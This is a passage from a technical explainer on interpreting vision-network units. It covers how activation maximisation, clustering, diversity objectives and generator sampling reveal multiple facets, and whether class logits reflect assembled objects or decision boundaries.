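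Reading a unit's weights instead of measuring its responses can also mislead. Voss and colleagues note that their images of a unit's weights at each position fail when one position responds to several very different things. Multiplying the weights of successive layers to estimate an early unit's effect on a later one can also make a unit that responds to either of two opposite facets seem unaffected by both. For example, some units of InceptionV1 detect the boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture on a given side raises the activation in one arrangement and lowers it in the other. These effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so the unit appears not to depend on fine texture.

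### Runs that start between two facets

If different regions readily developed into different facets, a run that started halfway between two facets should often end in a hybrid. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet's class units. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters and picked two photographs at random from different clusters. They made eight intermediate images by averaging the two pixel by pixel, gradually shifting the weight from one photograph to the other, and started a separate run from each image.

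For the ostrich unit, one photograph showed large ostrich heads against a blue sky and the other showed ostriches far away on a grassy plain. The runs produced one kind of scene or the other, not a blend. Even the runs that started from the unaltered photographs redrew the birds, and both results contained more than one ostrich. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the redrawing to combining optimisation with total variation and random shifts.

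The two scenes for the fishing reel unit were a distant fisherman against water and sky, and a fish on grass. Again the runs did not blend them. But the two runs at the fisherman end of the series produced a close-up of a reel, a common facet of the class, rather than either scene, and the fisherman appeared only in the third image. Nguyen and colleagues could not explain this. At the other end, the runs added more fish and no reels, although their objective was to activate the reel unit.

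The pepper runs started from a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, and seem to have ended with whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations:

- Stuffed and whole peppers share many details, such as colour and shiny skin, so the starting image may have been too weak a guide.
- The network may never have learned to associate stuffing with bell peppers.
- Whole peppers are much more common in the training photographs, so more starting points may lead to them, with steeper gradients along the way.

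Showing the network each part alone would also help distinguish these explanations. If a photograph of stuffing without pepper skin leaves the bell pepper logit unchanged, the second explanation becomes more likely. If it raises the logit, the network has learned the association, and the starting point or the gradients are a better explanation.

These results are evidence against the idea that a class unit with several facets must produce a mixed image and, at least for ostriches, against the square-root rule. Under that rule, adding a distant ostrich to an image of large heads should raise the score, yet the runs did not combine the two scenes. The evidence is not decisive, because a run may stop at a local peak before it finds the better mixture. Simple addition and inhibition both remain possible, and comparing the logits of single-facet and mixed images made with the same settings would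 help to choose between them.

The experiment is weaker evidence about runs that start from random noise. An average of two photographs already has a layout and colours that extend across the whole image. If one photograph is slightly dominant, it will probably dominate most regions and steer them towards the same facet. Random noise doesn't coordinate the regions in this way. This is also why starting from the average of a cluster of similar photographs can produce a single facet. Even in these runs, coordination was incomplete, as the inconsistent colours of the whole peppers show. The extra ostriches and fish also show that a run can settle on one facet and still repeat it.

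In CaffeNet's fully connected layers, however, Nguyen and colleagues found that many hidden units produced the same hybrid from very different starting points, as with the turtle and diver. Another fc6 unit produced a yellow dog combined with a bathtub, even when the starting images showed photocopiers or trucks. A badly chosen starting point probably didn't cause these mixtures. Converging on one image doesn't always create a hybrid either, since some fc7 units repeatedly produced a single recognisable thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird. The yellow dog and the bathtub therefore probably both activate their unit. Testing the unit on photographs of each alone would show whether it responds to either one or needs both.

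## Methods that show one facet at a time

Rerunning activation maximisation from different random noise is the simplest way to look for further facets of a unit, but the runs often produce nearly the same image. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers tried stronger ways to make the images differ, such as restricting the gradient's path through the network, choosing different starting images, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between images, or searching with a generator trained on real images. Any of these methods can add variety unrelated to the unit, so each needs a control.

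### Masks made from clusters of photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, studied the class units of a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Their method uses the rectifiers. For any image, each rectified unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), and the gradient flows back only through units that are on. Normally the current image decides which units these are. Wei and colleagues fixed the pattern for fc7 in advance:

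1. They recorded the fc7 activations of photographs from one class and grouped them into clusters, which they call topics.
2. They took the on/off pattern of one topic as a mask, with mⱼ = 1 for units that are on and mⱼ = 0 for the rest.
3. They maximised the class logit with the mask in place, so that only fc7 units typical of that topic could contribute: zₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼmⱼhⱼ + bₖ.

Different topics produced images of the same class that varied in scale, angle, colour, state or content. In the 2015 paper, the cluster supplies only the mask and the target is still the class logit, although *Feature Visualization* summarises the method as optimising for the centre of each cluster.

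Wei and colleagues also masked the 6 by 6 positions of the last pooling layer, leaving only a small block open at a time. The terrier unit produced a dog's head wherever the block was. The monastery unit produced doors when the block was low, windows when it was central, and domes when it was high.

Their paper helps explain mixed images with an argument about the last layer. The class logits are linear in the fc7 activations, so if two fc7 codes both have "orange" as their top class, any average of them does too. The logit of the average is also the average of the two logits. If one facet scores 20 and another 16, the code halfway between them scores 18. An average of two codes therefore never scores higher than the better of the two. If a mixed image scores higher than either facet alone, the layers below must have produced an fc7 code for it that is not just an average of the two.

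Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that the variety in these images comes from the class unit. They switched off random halves of fc6 and fc7, as dropout does during training, and ran the optimisation from two random starts for each mask. The images differed in pose, species, layout or scale, and the mask affected the style more than the start did. Since a random mask can also change the style, different images for different topics are weak evidence that the topics are facets. A fair control would compare each topic's mask with random masks that leave the same number of units on. People who do not know which mask produced which image could then try to match the images to the topic's photographs.

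Some of the colour differences may also come from the prior. To obtain natural colours, it pulls small patches of the image towards the most similar patches in a database. For class images, the database patches came from validation photographs of the same class. Nguyen and colleagues objected instead that the method showed only two facets per class unit and offered no systematic way to find the others.

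### Starting from the average of a cluster

Their own algorithm, published in 2016, leaves the network and the objective alone and changes only the starting image. For a class unit of CaffeNet it runs as follows:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record the fc7 code of each, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the codes vary most.
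3. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep photographs with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into k = 10 clusters with k-means.
5. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation from each of these averages.

Averages of 15 photographs worked better than averages of 1, 50, 100 or 200. Each run alternates between a step that raises the unit's activation and an inner loop of 100 iterations that searches for a smoother image close to the result.

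A hidden unit has no class of its own, so the algorithm starts from the 1,000 photographs in the 50,000-image validation set that activate the unit most strongly. The codes come from the unit's own layer. For a convolutional channel, the algorithm crops each photograph to the patch that can affect one position, and the code lists the values of all channels at that position (384 numbers in conv3). Using only 25 to 150 photographs brought no visible improvement.

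The results for class units were varied and often easy to recognise. The bell pepper unit produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. The cinema unit gave rows of seats facing a stage, and the outside of the building by day and by night. The bow tie unit gave a tie alone, one or two people wearing ties, and cats wearing them. The grocery store unit's images of produce, a cashier and a shopfront, described earlier, come from the same algorithm.

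### Facets at different depths

Nguyen and colleagues applied the algorithm to units in all eight layers. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers. The images began to differ from conv3 upwards, first slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face versus a distant pair of ostriches. They attribute the trend to invariance, meaning that units in higher layers keep responding when colour, number, pose or context changes.

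A simpler explanation for some of the trend may be that a first-layer unit receives input from only a tiny patch of the image, too small to contain two ostriches or a shopfront. The units and images were also picked by hand to show variety, so the pictures can't be used to measure how fast variety grows with depth.

The images for units in fc6 and fc7 often combined different objects, such as the turtle and diver of the "something underwater" unit, whereas the images for each class unit in fc8 showed different facets of one concept. The procedure explains this for some of the class images, since every starting photograph came from the class. But Nguyen and colleagues also started from the 1,000 validation photographs that most strongly activated a class unit, most of which belong to other classes. When they generated images for the ostrich unit from an average of other birds, or of wild dogs,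 cows and giraffes, the results still showed ostriches.

This is good evidence that the unit determined the object in those images. It also makes the hidden units look less exceptional. Like the ostrich unit with giraffes, the fc6 unit that turned photocopiers and trucks into a yellow dog drew unrelated starting images towards its preferred content. The difference is that only the ostrich unit's preferred content has a simple name.

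### What the starting image contributes

The background is harder to attribute to the unit. For the milk can unit, a run that used strong smoothing and emphasised the centre, but did not start from an average photograph, produced a can with no background. When the run started from an average photograph with a blurred brown area, it produced a can on a table. The unit may respond to tables, or the brown area may have remained because nothing in the objective removed it.

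Objects seem to depend less on the starting image. The cheeseburger and the milk can both came out smaller than their outlines in the average images, so the optimisation had not just sharpened what was already there. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the average supplies a general layout of colours and the optimisation fills in details to suit it. Alternatively, the average may contain faint copies of its photographs, and the optimisation may recover one of them. Runs that started from blends of two photographs partly fit this second explanation. They usually ended in one facet, but they did not reproduce the details of either photograph.

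A direct control is to start runs for a different unit from the same ten averages. If a run for the cinema unit, started from the average of the green peppers, also ends with a green background, the green is poor evidence about the bell pepper unit. One could also recolour an average before the run, for example by making the green peppers blue. If the run for the bell pepper unit turns them green again, the colour comes from the unit.

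### Where the clustering method fails

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand and left finding the true number of facets as an open problem. They used the largest cluster to represent a class, but warn that it may be large either because it holds the most typical photographs or because k-means could not divide a shapeless group.

The method can also miss a facet that the photographs clearly contain. One bell pepper cluster consisted of stuffed peppers, but neither the run started from its average nor the runs started from blended photographs recovered them.

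The yellow dog raises the same difficulty for hidden units. If photographs of photocopiers and trucks both strongly activate the unit, they suggest that it has several facets, while its optimised images suggest only one. A single repeated image therefore cannot establish that a unit has a single facet. That would also require comparing how strongly the photocopier photographs and the yellow dog activate the unit. If the photographs reach a large share of the dog's activation, photocopiers are part of what the unit responds to, even though no optimisation run produces them. Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep the runs apart by penalising movement away from the average image's code in a high layer, but early experiments showed no improvement.

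### Rewarding differences between images

The diversity term in *Feature Visualization* takes its measure of difference from artistic style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. For each image, the program records the activations of every channel in a chosen layer and computes a Gram matrix:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ over positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

Entry Gᵢⱼ is large if channels i and j are active at the same positions. The diversity term compares these matrices for every pair of images p and q:

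C = − Σₚ Σ_{q≠p} vec(Gₚ)·vec(G_q) / (‖vec(Gₚ)‖ ‖vec(G_q)‖)

Here vec writes a matrix as one list of numbers, and each fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which lies between 0 and 1 when the activations are rectified. The program maximises λC plus the sum of the unit's activations over all the images, where the weight λ sets how strongly it favours differences between the images.

To illustrate this with the car example from the previous section, suppose an image has four regions and the chosen layer has one channel each for front views, rear views and eyes. Each channel is 1 wherever its feature appears and 0 elsewhere.

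| First image | Second image | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Four fronts | Four rears | 0 |
| Two fronts, two rears | The same, in other places | 1 |
| Two fronts, two rears | One front, one rear, two eyes | 0.58 |

The first pair has the lowest similarity, so the term favours separate facets. The second pair counts as identical because the Gram matrix sums over positions and so discards spatial arrangement. The term rewards the third pair for eyes, even if the unit doesn't respond to them. *Feature Visualization* reports this side effect in real images, so different pictures of balls or fur need to be checked against dataset examples.

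The result also depends on the weight λ. For example, the unit that computes √F + √R, where F and R are the numbers of front and rear views, responds most strongly to a single image that mixes the two. With two images and no eyes, both images stay evenly mixed when λ is below about 0.24. Between about 0.24 and 1.22, the best pair has three fronts and one rear in one image and the reverse in the other. The views separate completely only when λ is above about 1.22. The method can therefore produce clean single-facet images for a unit that responds most strongly to mixtures, and it can fail to separate facets because the weight is too small.

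For unit 4e:55, the diversity term gave separate images of cats, foxes and cars. The term contains no information about these objects and the images did not start from photographs, so the objects probably reflect features that activate the unit. For smaller differences, such as an added eye, one can remove the detail and measure the activation again. If the activation stays the same, the diversity term added the detail.

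### How much variety the earlier methods miss

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) argued in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that different starting images and random sampling understate the variety of images a unit responds to. Their example is a model of a complex cell, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. In the model, every position of the bands gives more than 80 per cent of the highest activation, but one gives slightly more than the rest. Four of six ordinary runs found that position. A researcher seeing that one striped patch would wrongly conclude that the cell needs the bands in exactly that place.

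The problem is that activation maximisation looks for peaks, and a broad plateau with a small bump on it has only one. Cadena and colleagues therefore search for a set of images with the objective

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where P is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a model of natural images, and d is the distance between the activations of two images in the layer just below the unit. The last term looks only at the two most similar images in the set. An average over all pairs would be a poor substitute: for the striped patches, it would be highest with half the images at one position of the bands and half at the opposite position, and none in between. The Gram term in *Feature Visualization* adds up all pairs, so it could leave similar gaps.

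They then made the images more varied by increasing λ as far as possible while keeping the average activation above 90 per cent of its maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, the distance between the two most similar images grew at least twofold, and in some units a hundredfold. The images varied much less for units in the same network with random weights. The objective and the image prior were the same for both networks, so the difference must come from what VGG-19 had learned.

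The units in these experiments were in early and middle layers, such as conv3_1, the fifth convolutional layer of VGG-19. Some responded to a grid regardless of its rotation or the position of its lines, and others to a circular shape in a range of sizes and colours. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50 were far more sensitive to the position of a pattern, so the result does not necessarily hold for other networks, let alone for late units.

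Even so, the result weakens the evidence for the depth trend in the 2016 images. Low layers may show no visible facets because the runs all reached the same local maximum. The same could happen with a late unit, but the random-weight control would need care there, because images can differ in many more ways that have nothing to do with the unit. Each image should also stay above 90 per cent, since an average can hide one weak image among several strong ones.

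### Sampling through a learned generator

A generator trained on photographs, as described in the first section, changes which images a search can reach. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, compared generators that take codes from different CaffeNet layers. Codes from fc6 gave much more coherent images than codes from convolutional layers, which gave repeated fragments. Each number in a convolutional code describes one small area, so the search must adjust many areas without coordinating them. An fc6 code covers the whole image and can represent how many objects there are and where.

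The method's images could be coherent without being varied, since different random starts often led to the same type of image. For the class "cardoon", a plant related to the artichoke, it kept producing a close-up of a single plant on a green background. These images resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most strongly, but random photographs from the class were much more diverse.

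Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for one best code with sampling. Their update for a code h is

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(c | G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + ε₂ (R(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₃ξ

The first change raises the probability that the classifier assigns to class c for the generated picture G(h). The second moves the code towards R(h), the output of a denoising autoencoder, which is a network trained to repair corrupted examples. Its corrections point towards more typical codes. The last adds random noise ξ so that the search doesn't settle on one peak. In one version, ε₁ was 1 and the other two step sizes were 10⁻⁵.

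The objective has also changed, from the logit to the logarithm of the probability. As the probability approaches 1, the gradient fades, so the search has little effect on how strongly the image resembles a cardoon and can move between images that the classifier already accepts. The logit has no upper limit, so maximising it can pull every run towards the strongest example. Sampling therefore shows more of what the network accepts as a class, but is less informative about what activates the class unit most.

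The results also depended heavily on the design of the prior. An autoencoder for pixels moved slowly between images and modelled them poorly. One for fc6 codes moved faster, but the pictures were about as uniform as before. Variety and quality improved when the autoencoder included the picture itself, with a generator turning a code into a picture and an encoder turning the picture back into a code. The final version produced pictures of cardoons that were closer in diversity to random photographs from the class.

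The class unit did not change, so the added variety must come from the prior and the sampling. Each image only has to produce a high enough score from the unit. The images are therefore useful for finding candidate facets, but they are weak evidence of how the unit distinguishes those facets from one another or from other classes.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs* includes a good control for the prior, using three networks that were each trained on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered copies. For the first network, the copies were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order; for the second, their colour channels were exchanged; for the third, they were blurred. With the same generator, visualisations of the class units for altered photographs showed cut-up objects, exchanged colours and blurred details respectively, while those for ordinary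 photographs often looked normal. The generator therefore did not simply impose whole objects and natural colours on every unit.

The same design could test whether a facet comes from the unit or the generator. One could train a new classifier on images without green peppers and keep the generator, which was trained with them. If sampling for the new classifier's bell pepper unit produces green peppers as often as before, their appearance is weak evidence of what the original unit learned. If they become rarer, the original unit influences how often they appear. A few may remain, because a unit trained on red and yellow peppers can still respond to the shape of a green one.

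### Asking for a facet by theme

By 2021, researchers were also studying units whose facets had almost no pixels or shapes in common. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network. One of its units responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI's post on the same work, *multimodal neurons*, describes such units as extreme examples of multifaceted units. In a sample of 50 units from this layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent interpretable, 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 6 per cent not yet interpretable.

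Their faceted feature visualisation asks for a theme, such as text, faces or buildings, and looks for an image that combines the theme with the unit's own preferences:

1. Collect images that share the theme. For faces, Goh and colleagues used two collections of portraits, and for architecture, interiors and nature a collection of scenes.
2. Train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these images from ordinary photographs by the activations of a lower layer. The probe gives each activation a weight w, positive if it indicates the theme.
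3. Maximise f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x))).

In the last formula, g(x) is the list of lower-layer activations, f computes the chosen unit's response from that list, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) is an activation times the gradient of the response with respect to it, which is roughly that activation's contribution to the response.

A linear example makes the formula easier to read. If f is a weighted sum with no constant, the contributions add up to f itself, and the whole objective becomes

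Σᵢ (1 + wᵢ) gᵢ ∂f/∂gᵢ

The method then optimises an image for the same unit, giving more weight to contributions typical of the theme and less to those typical of ordinary photographs. Suppose a unit responds to eyes but not skin, and the probe gives both a weight of 1 for "face". Adding the probe's score to the objective would reward skin as much as eyes. The faceted objective adds nothing for skin because skin contributes nothing to the unit's activation. Goh and colleagues tried adding the probe's score instead and got much worse images, which they explain by its failure to filter out features that don't contribute to the unit.

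The researcher chooses the themes, so this method can test whether a unit has a text facet but cannot list the facets it has. It may also exaggerate a weak facet, since a large weight can turn a small contribution into the main subject of the image. Scoring the finished image with f alone, without the added term, would show how strongly it activates the unit.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares the Spider-Man unit with an InceptionV1 unit that responds to photographs of people but barely to drawings of faces or to text. The InceptionV1 unit is a useful negative control. One could train a text probe on InceptionV1 and use it to visualise the unit's text facet. If the result contains convincing words, the method can produce a facet that the unit lacks.

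Labelled photographs can show whether a facet in an optimised image also appears in real images, and how strongly those images activate the unit. For a CLIP unit that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues gathered about 650 images from across the unit's range of activations. A labeller sorted them into categories without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. More than 90 per cent of the images with the highest activations were related to Trump, and those with weaker activations included images of associates such as Mike Pence.

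### Methods since 2025

Recent work still tries to separate mixed images, often by starting from a concept that another method has found. Görgün and colleagues show four images generated by MACO for ResNet-50, each of which strongly activates unrelated concepts. Beside each image, they show the concepts separately, using their own method, VITAL. They also visualise the five leading concepts found by CRAFT, a method that breaks a layer's activations into recurring components.

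VITAL optimises an image so that its activations match those of real photographs. It sorts both sets of activations, pairs them by rank, and reduces the squared differences between the pairs, as Görgün and colleagues explain in their supplement. The result can look more natural than an image made by maximising one activation. But the photographs influence the image at every step, whereas in the 2016 clustering method they only supplied the starting image. A suitable control would be to repeat the run with photographs of something that hardly activates the unit. If the resulting image is just as clear, clarity is not evidence of a facet.

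Mixed images are also a problem outside classifiers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimises images for single channels in a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise over many steps. One channel gave fragments of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. The paper treats this channel as polysemantic, but its dataset examples were all animals, including dogs, cats and bears, so the channel could instead be multifaceted or respond to something as broad as fur.

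Another channel in the study produced butterfly-like shapes at one step of the generation process and, at two others, noise that changed with the random seed. Its activation reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5. Images that differ from run to run can therefore activate a channel far more strongly than any natural image without showing facets. Comparing several seeds is an easy way to check for this, because only a facet should reappear in a recognisable form.

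*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead changes the network by splitting a channel into several new ones, so that ordinary activation maximisation can show each concept separately.

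## Assembled object or decision boundary: what each reading claims

Separating a unit's facets can turn one muddled image into several clear ones. But even a clear image of a whole pepper is consistent with two accounts of what the unit computes.

Under the assembly reading, a late unit detects an object or scene by combining parts that earlier layers detect. The parts must occur together, often in a certain arrangement. The unit's response to two such parts together should exceed the sum of its responses to each alone, and that response should fall when the parts swap places.

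Under the boundary reading, a late unit adds up any cues that separate some classes from others. The weight of a cue depends on how well it distinguishes the classes. No single part of the object is necessary, and a cue need not belong to the object. Snow, for example, can count towards a class, and a cue typical of a rival class can count against it.

The readings lead to different expectations for an optimised image:

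| | Assembly reading | Boundary reading |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the object | All the main parts, including those that rival classes share | Mainly the parts that rivals lack |
| Arrangement | As on a real object | Unimportant |
| Surroundings | Only if the unit detects a scene | Present if they distinguish the class |
| Cues for rival classes | No particular expectation | Absent, even where photographs usually contain them |

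Both readings can be true of the same network, because a network first builds features and then weighs them. It might assemble a dog's head from eyes, ears and a snout, and then use the head as one cue among many.

### The class logit and the boundary

Let φ(x) be the list of penultimate values for an image x, which earlier formulas wrote as h. The logit of class k is

f_k = w_k·φ + b_k

and the network chooses the class with the highest logit. The boundary between classes i and j consists of the points where their logits are equal:

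(w_i − w_j)·φ + b_i − b_j = 0

A point's distance from this boundary, measured in the space of penultimate values, is (f_i − f_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖. Raising the logit of class i most quickly means moving φ along w_i, and a step of length s in that direction changes f_i − f_j by

s(‖w_i‖² − w_i·w_j)/‖w_i‖

If the two weight vectors have the same length but different directions, this change is positive. The run therefore moves away from the boundary and ends well inside the region of class i. So the boundary reading predicts an image full of cues whose weights differ between the classes, rather than a borderline image such as an animal that could be either a husky or a wolf.

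### A husky and a wolf

A constructed example shows how far apart the two kinds of image can be. Suppose the penultimate layer has three units, which respond to a dog-like head, to snow and to a collar. In that order, the class weights are

w_husky = (2, 0, 1), w_wolf = (2, 1, 0)

and both constants are zero. The three values cannot be negative, because a rectifier precedes them. In place of a prior, let φ have length 1, so that more of one feature leaves less room for the others.

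The husky logit is highest when φ points in the direction of w_husky, at (0.894, 0, 0.447), which represents mostly head with some collar. The difference between the logits is the collar value minus the snow value, so it is highest at (0, 0, 1), which represents only a collar.

| Image (head, snow, collar) | Husky logit | Wolf logit | Difference | Husky probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.894, 0, 0.447) | 2.24 | 1.79 | 0.45 | 61% |
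| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |

The head has the largest weight for the husky class but doesn't help tell huskies from wolves, because the decision depends on differences between the classes' weights. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the size of a weight in a linear score shows how much its input matters for the class, but this applies only to the score. The logit image has more than twice the husky logit of the collar image but is less than half as far from the boundary (0.32 against 0.71).

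### Maximising the logit or the probability

Removing the head lowers the husky logit from 2.24 to 1 but raises the husky probability from 61 to 73 per cent, because the wolf logit falls further. Simonyan and colleagues said they maximised the logit because an optimisation run can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent".

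The gradient shows what the probability objective rewards. For the logarithm of p_k, the probability of class k, the gradient with respect to φ is

Σⱼ pⱼ(w_k − wⱼ)

This is a sum of boundary directions, each weighted by the current probability of the rival class. Early in a run from noise, when all classes may be about equally likely, every rival has about the same weight. Once the image looks like a dog, most of the remaining probability belongs to similar dogs and wolves, so the sum points mainly towards whatever separates the husky from them.

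*Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but offers the rival explanation that optimising through the softmax may be harder. The gradient of the probability has an extra factor p_k, which is about 0.001 at the start of a run with 1,000 classes. Taking the logarithm removes that factor. However, *Feature Visualization* found that an equivalent objective, which usually makes the optimisation easier, worked no better than the raw probability. This is some evidence against the rival explanation, though other difficulties remain, such as the gradient fading as p_k approaches 1.

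Maximising f_husky − f_wolf would help to distinguish the explanations, because this objective has no softmax but still rewards suppressing the wolf logit. If its images were as poor as those from maximising the probability, suppression would be the more likely cause.

Heat maps of real photographs suggest that the logits of related classes share evidence, as in the example. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) compares maps of the evidence for the three highest-scoring classes. When the classes are similar, such as several breeds of dog, the logit maps look much alike, while the probability maps look rather different. *Score-CAM* (2019) weights a layer's channels by a class score to produce a heat map. For a photograph with a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the map for the cat logit highlighted both animals, while the map for the cat probability picked out the cat.

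### Adding the same vector to every class

The choice of the logit brings a further problem. Suppose that someone adds the same vector v to the weights of every class. Each logit becomes

f_k + v·φ

All logits rise or fall by the same amount, so their differences, the probabilities and every decision stay the same. But the image that maximises a single logit can change completely.

Subtracting the mean of the two weight vectors, (2, 0.5, 0.5), leaves the husky with (0, −0.5, 0.5) and the wolf with (0, 0.5, −0.5). The husky's optimised image then contains only a collar. Adding (0, 5, 0) to both original vectors instead gives the husky (2, 5, 1), and its image becomes mostly snow, at about (0.37, 0.91, 0.18). Snow still favours the wolf exactly as much as before, but nobody could guess that from this image alone.

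Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalise this point in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can alter each logit's gradient arbitrarily. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in a working network. A change to the final layer made every logit depend strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. This greatly changed the heat maps based on logits, but not the output probabilities or the heat maps based on them.

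In principle, this could also happen without deliberate tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs might produce networks with identical outputs but very different logit gradients. Training rewards only correct probabilities, so it does not constrain the part that all logits share, as *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes.

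### Why trained weights are nearly centred

Ordinary training leaves little of this freedom. For one training image, the gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)φ, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities p_k and the labels y_k each sum to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over all classes. Gradient descent therefore cannot change the sum of the class weight vectors, and their average stays at its initial value. Initial weights are usually random with a mean of zero, so for 1,000 classes this average is only about 3 per cent of the size of a typical initial weight.

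Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks the sum further. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al. (2020) showed mathematically that the sum decays exponentially to zero at a rate that depends on the strength of the weight decay and not on the data. Their measurements on VGG-16, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, matched the prediction almost perfectly.

In the husky example, the squared lengths of the two original weight vectors add up to 10, and those of the centred vectors add up to 1. Both pairs produce the same decisions, so the penalty pushes the weights towards the centred pair. Training methods such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, need not preserve the sum of the weight vectors, but weight decay still pulls that sum towards zero.

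A centred logit has a simple meaning. With K classes and centred weights, and leaving aside a constant,

f_k = (1/K) Σⱼ (f_k − fⱼ)

So the logit is the class's average lead over all classes. The logit objective weights every other class equally, while the probability objective gives most weight to those closest in score. If it is unclear whether a network is centred, subtracting the mean class weight vector before the run will centre it. This takes almost no computation and leaves the network's decisions unchanged.

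### Shared features among 1,000 classes

Centring removed the head when there were only two classes, but it has little effect with 1,000. Suppose that 100 dog-like classes have a weight of 2 on the head and the other 900 have 0, that only the wolf class uses snow, and only the husky class uses the collar. The mean weights for head, snow and collar are then (0.2, 0.001, 0.001), and the husky's centred weights are (1.8, −0.001, 0.999). Its optimised image is (0.874, 0, 0.485), almost the same as the original.

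The head remains because it separates the husky from 900 classes, although it doesn't separate the husky from the other 99. Features shared by even more classes can also remain. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) counts 398 animals among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If all 398 shared the head feature, the husky's centred weight for it would still be 1.2, and the head would still be the largest part of the image.

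A husky image that shows a general dog's head, with nothing specific to huskies, is weak evidence for the assembly reading over the boundary reading. A unit that only adds up evidence against the 999 other classes would produce the same head, since most of those classes are not dogs.

A better test would be to change the competing classes by keeping a trained network up to its penultimate layer and training a new output layer on dog breeds alone. In the constructed example, every class would then give the head the same weight, so centring would remove the head and leave only the collar. If the real husky image still showed a complete head, the boundary reading would need another explanation, such as that the penultimate units themselves respond to whole heads of particular breeds.

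### Where the network can use arrangement

Under the assembly reading, arrangement often matters, but not every layer has access to it. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, each penultimate value is the average of one channel c over N positions, so the class logit is

f_k = b_k + (1/N) Σₚ Σ_c w_kc a_c(p)

where a_c(p) is the channel's activation at position p. Moving the activations to other positions changes the order of the sum and nothing else. A class unit in these networks therefore cannot tell an eye above a nose from a nose above an eye, if separate channels detect eyes and noses. Any spatial assembly must happen earlier, as in the dog-head circuit of InceptionV1, where the weights specify on which side of a neck the head belongs. A single channel of the last block can respond to an eye above a nose, and the class unit can then use that channel.

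AlexNet and CaffeNet differ because each fc6 unit has a separate weight for every channel at every position of the last pooling layer. With 256 channels and 6 by 6 positions, each unit has 9,216 weights. Suppose an fc6 unit gives a weight of 1 to an eye in the upper half and 1 to a nose in the lower half, then adds a constant of −1.5. A face in the normal arrangement scores 0.5. Either part alone scores −0.5 and the swapped arrangement scores −1.5, and the rectifier turns both scores into zero. This unit assembles a simple face from parts that lie far apart.

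A class unit cannot impose such a requirement in any of these networks, even one that ignores position. Its logit is a weighted sum of penultimate values, so a head contributes the same amount whether or not a collar is present. If the husky logit rises more for a head and a collar together than the sum of its rises for each alone, the interaction must come from the layers below.

Two ways of shuffling would show where the network assembles parts into an object. Shuffling the positions of the last block's activations in ResNet-50 leaves the class logit unchanged by construction. Shuffling pieces of the photograph affects the earlier layers too, so a large fall in the logit would suggest that those layers use the arrangement of the parts. This second shuffle creates artificial edges between the pieces, so a fair comparison would cut the photograph along the same lines without moving anything.

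### Neural collapse

A class's average photograph and the cues that distinguish it from its rivals need not coincide. But under certain conditions, training brings them together. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks long after they had stopped making errors on the training images. They used three types of network and seven datasets, including ImageNet, and found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

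- The penultimate values of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means, after subtraction of the mean over all images, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
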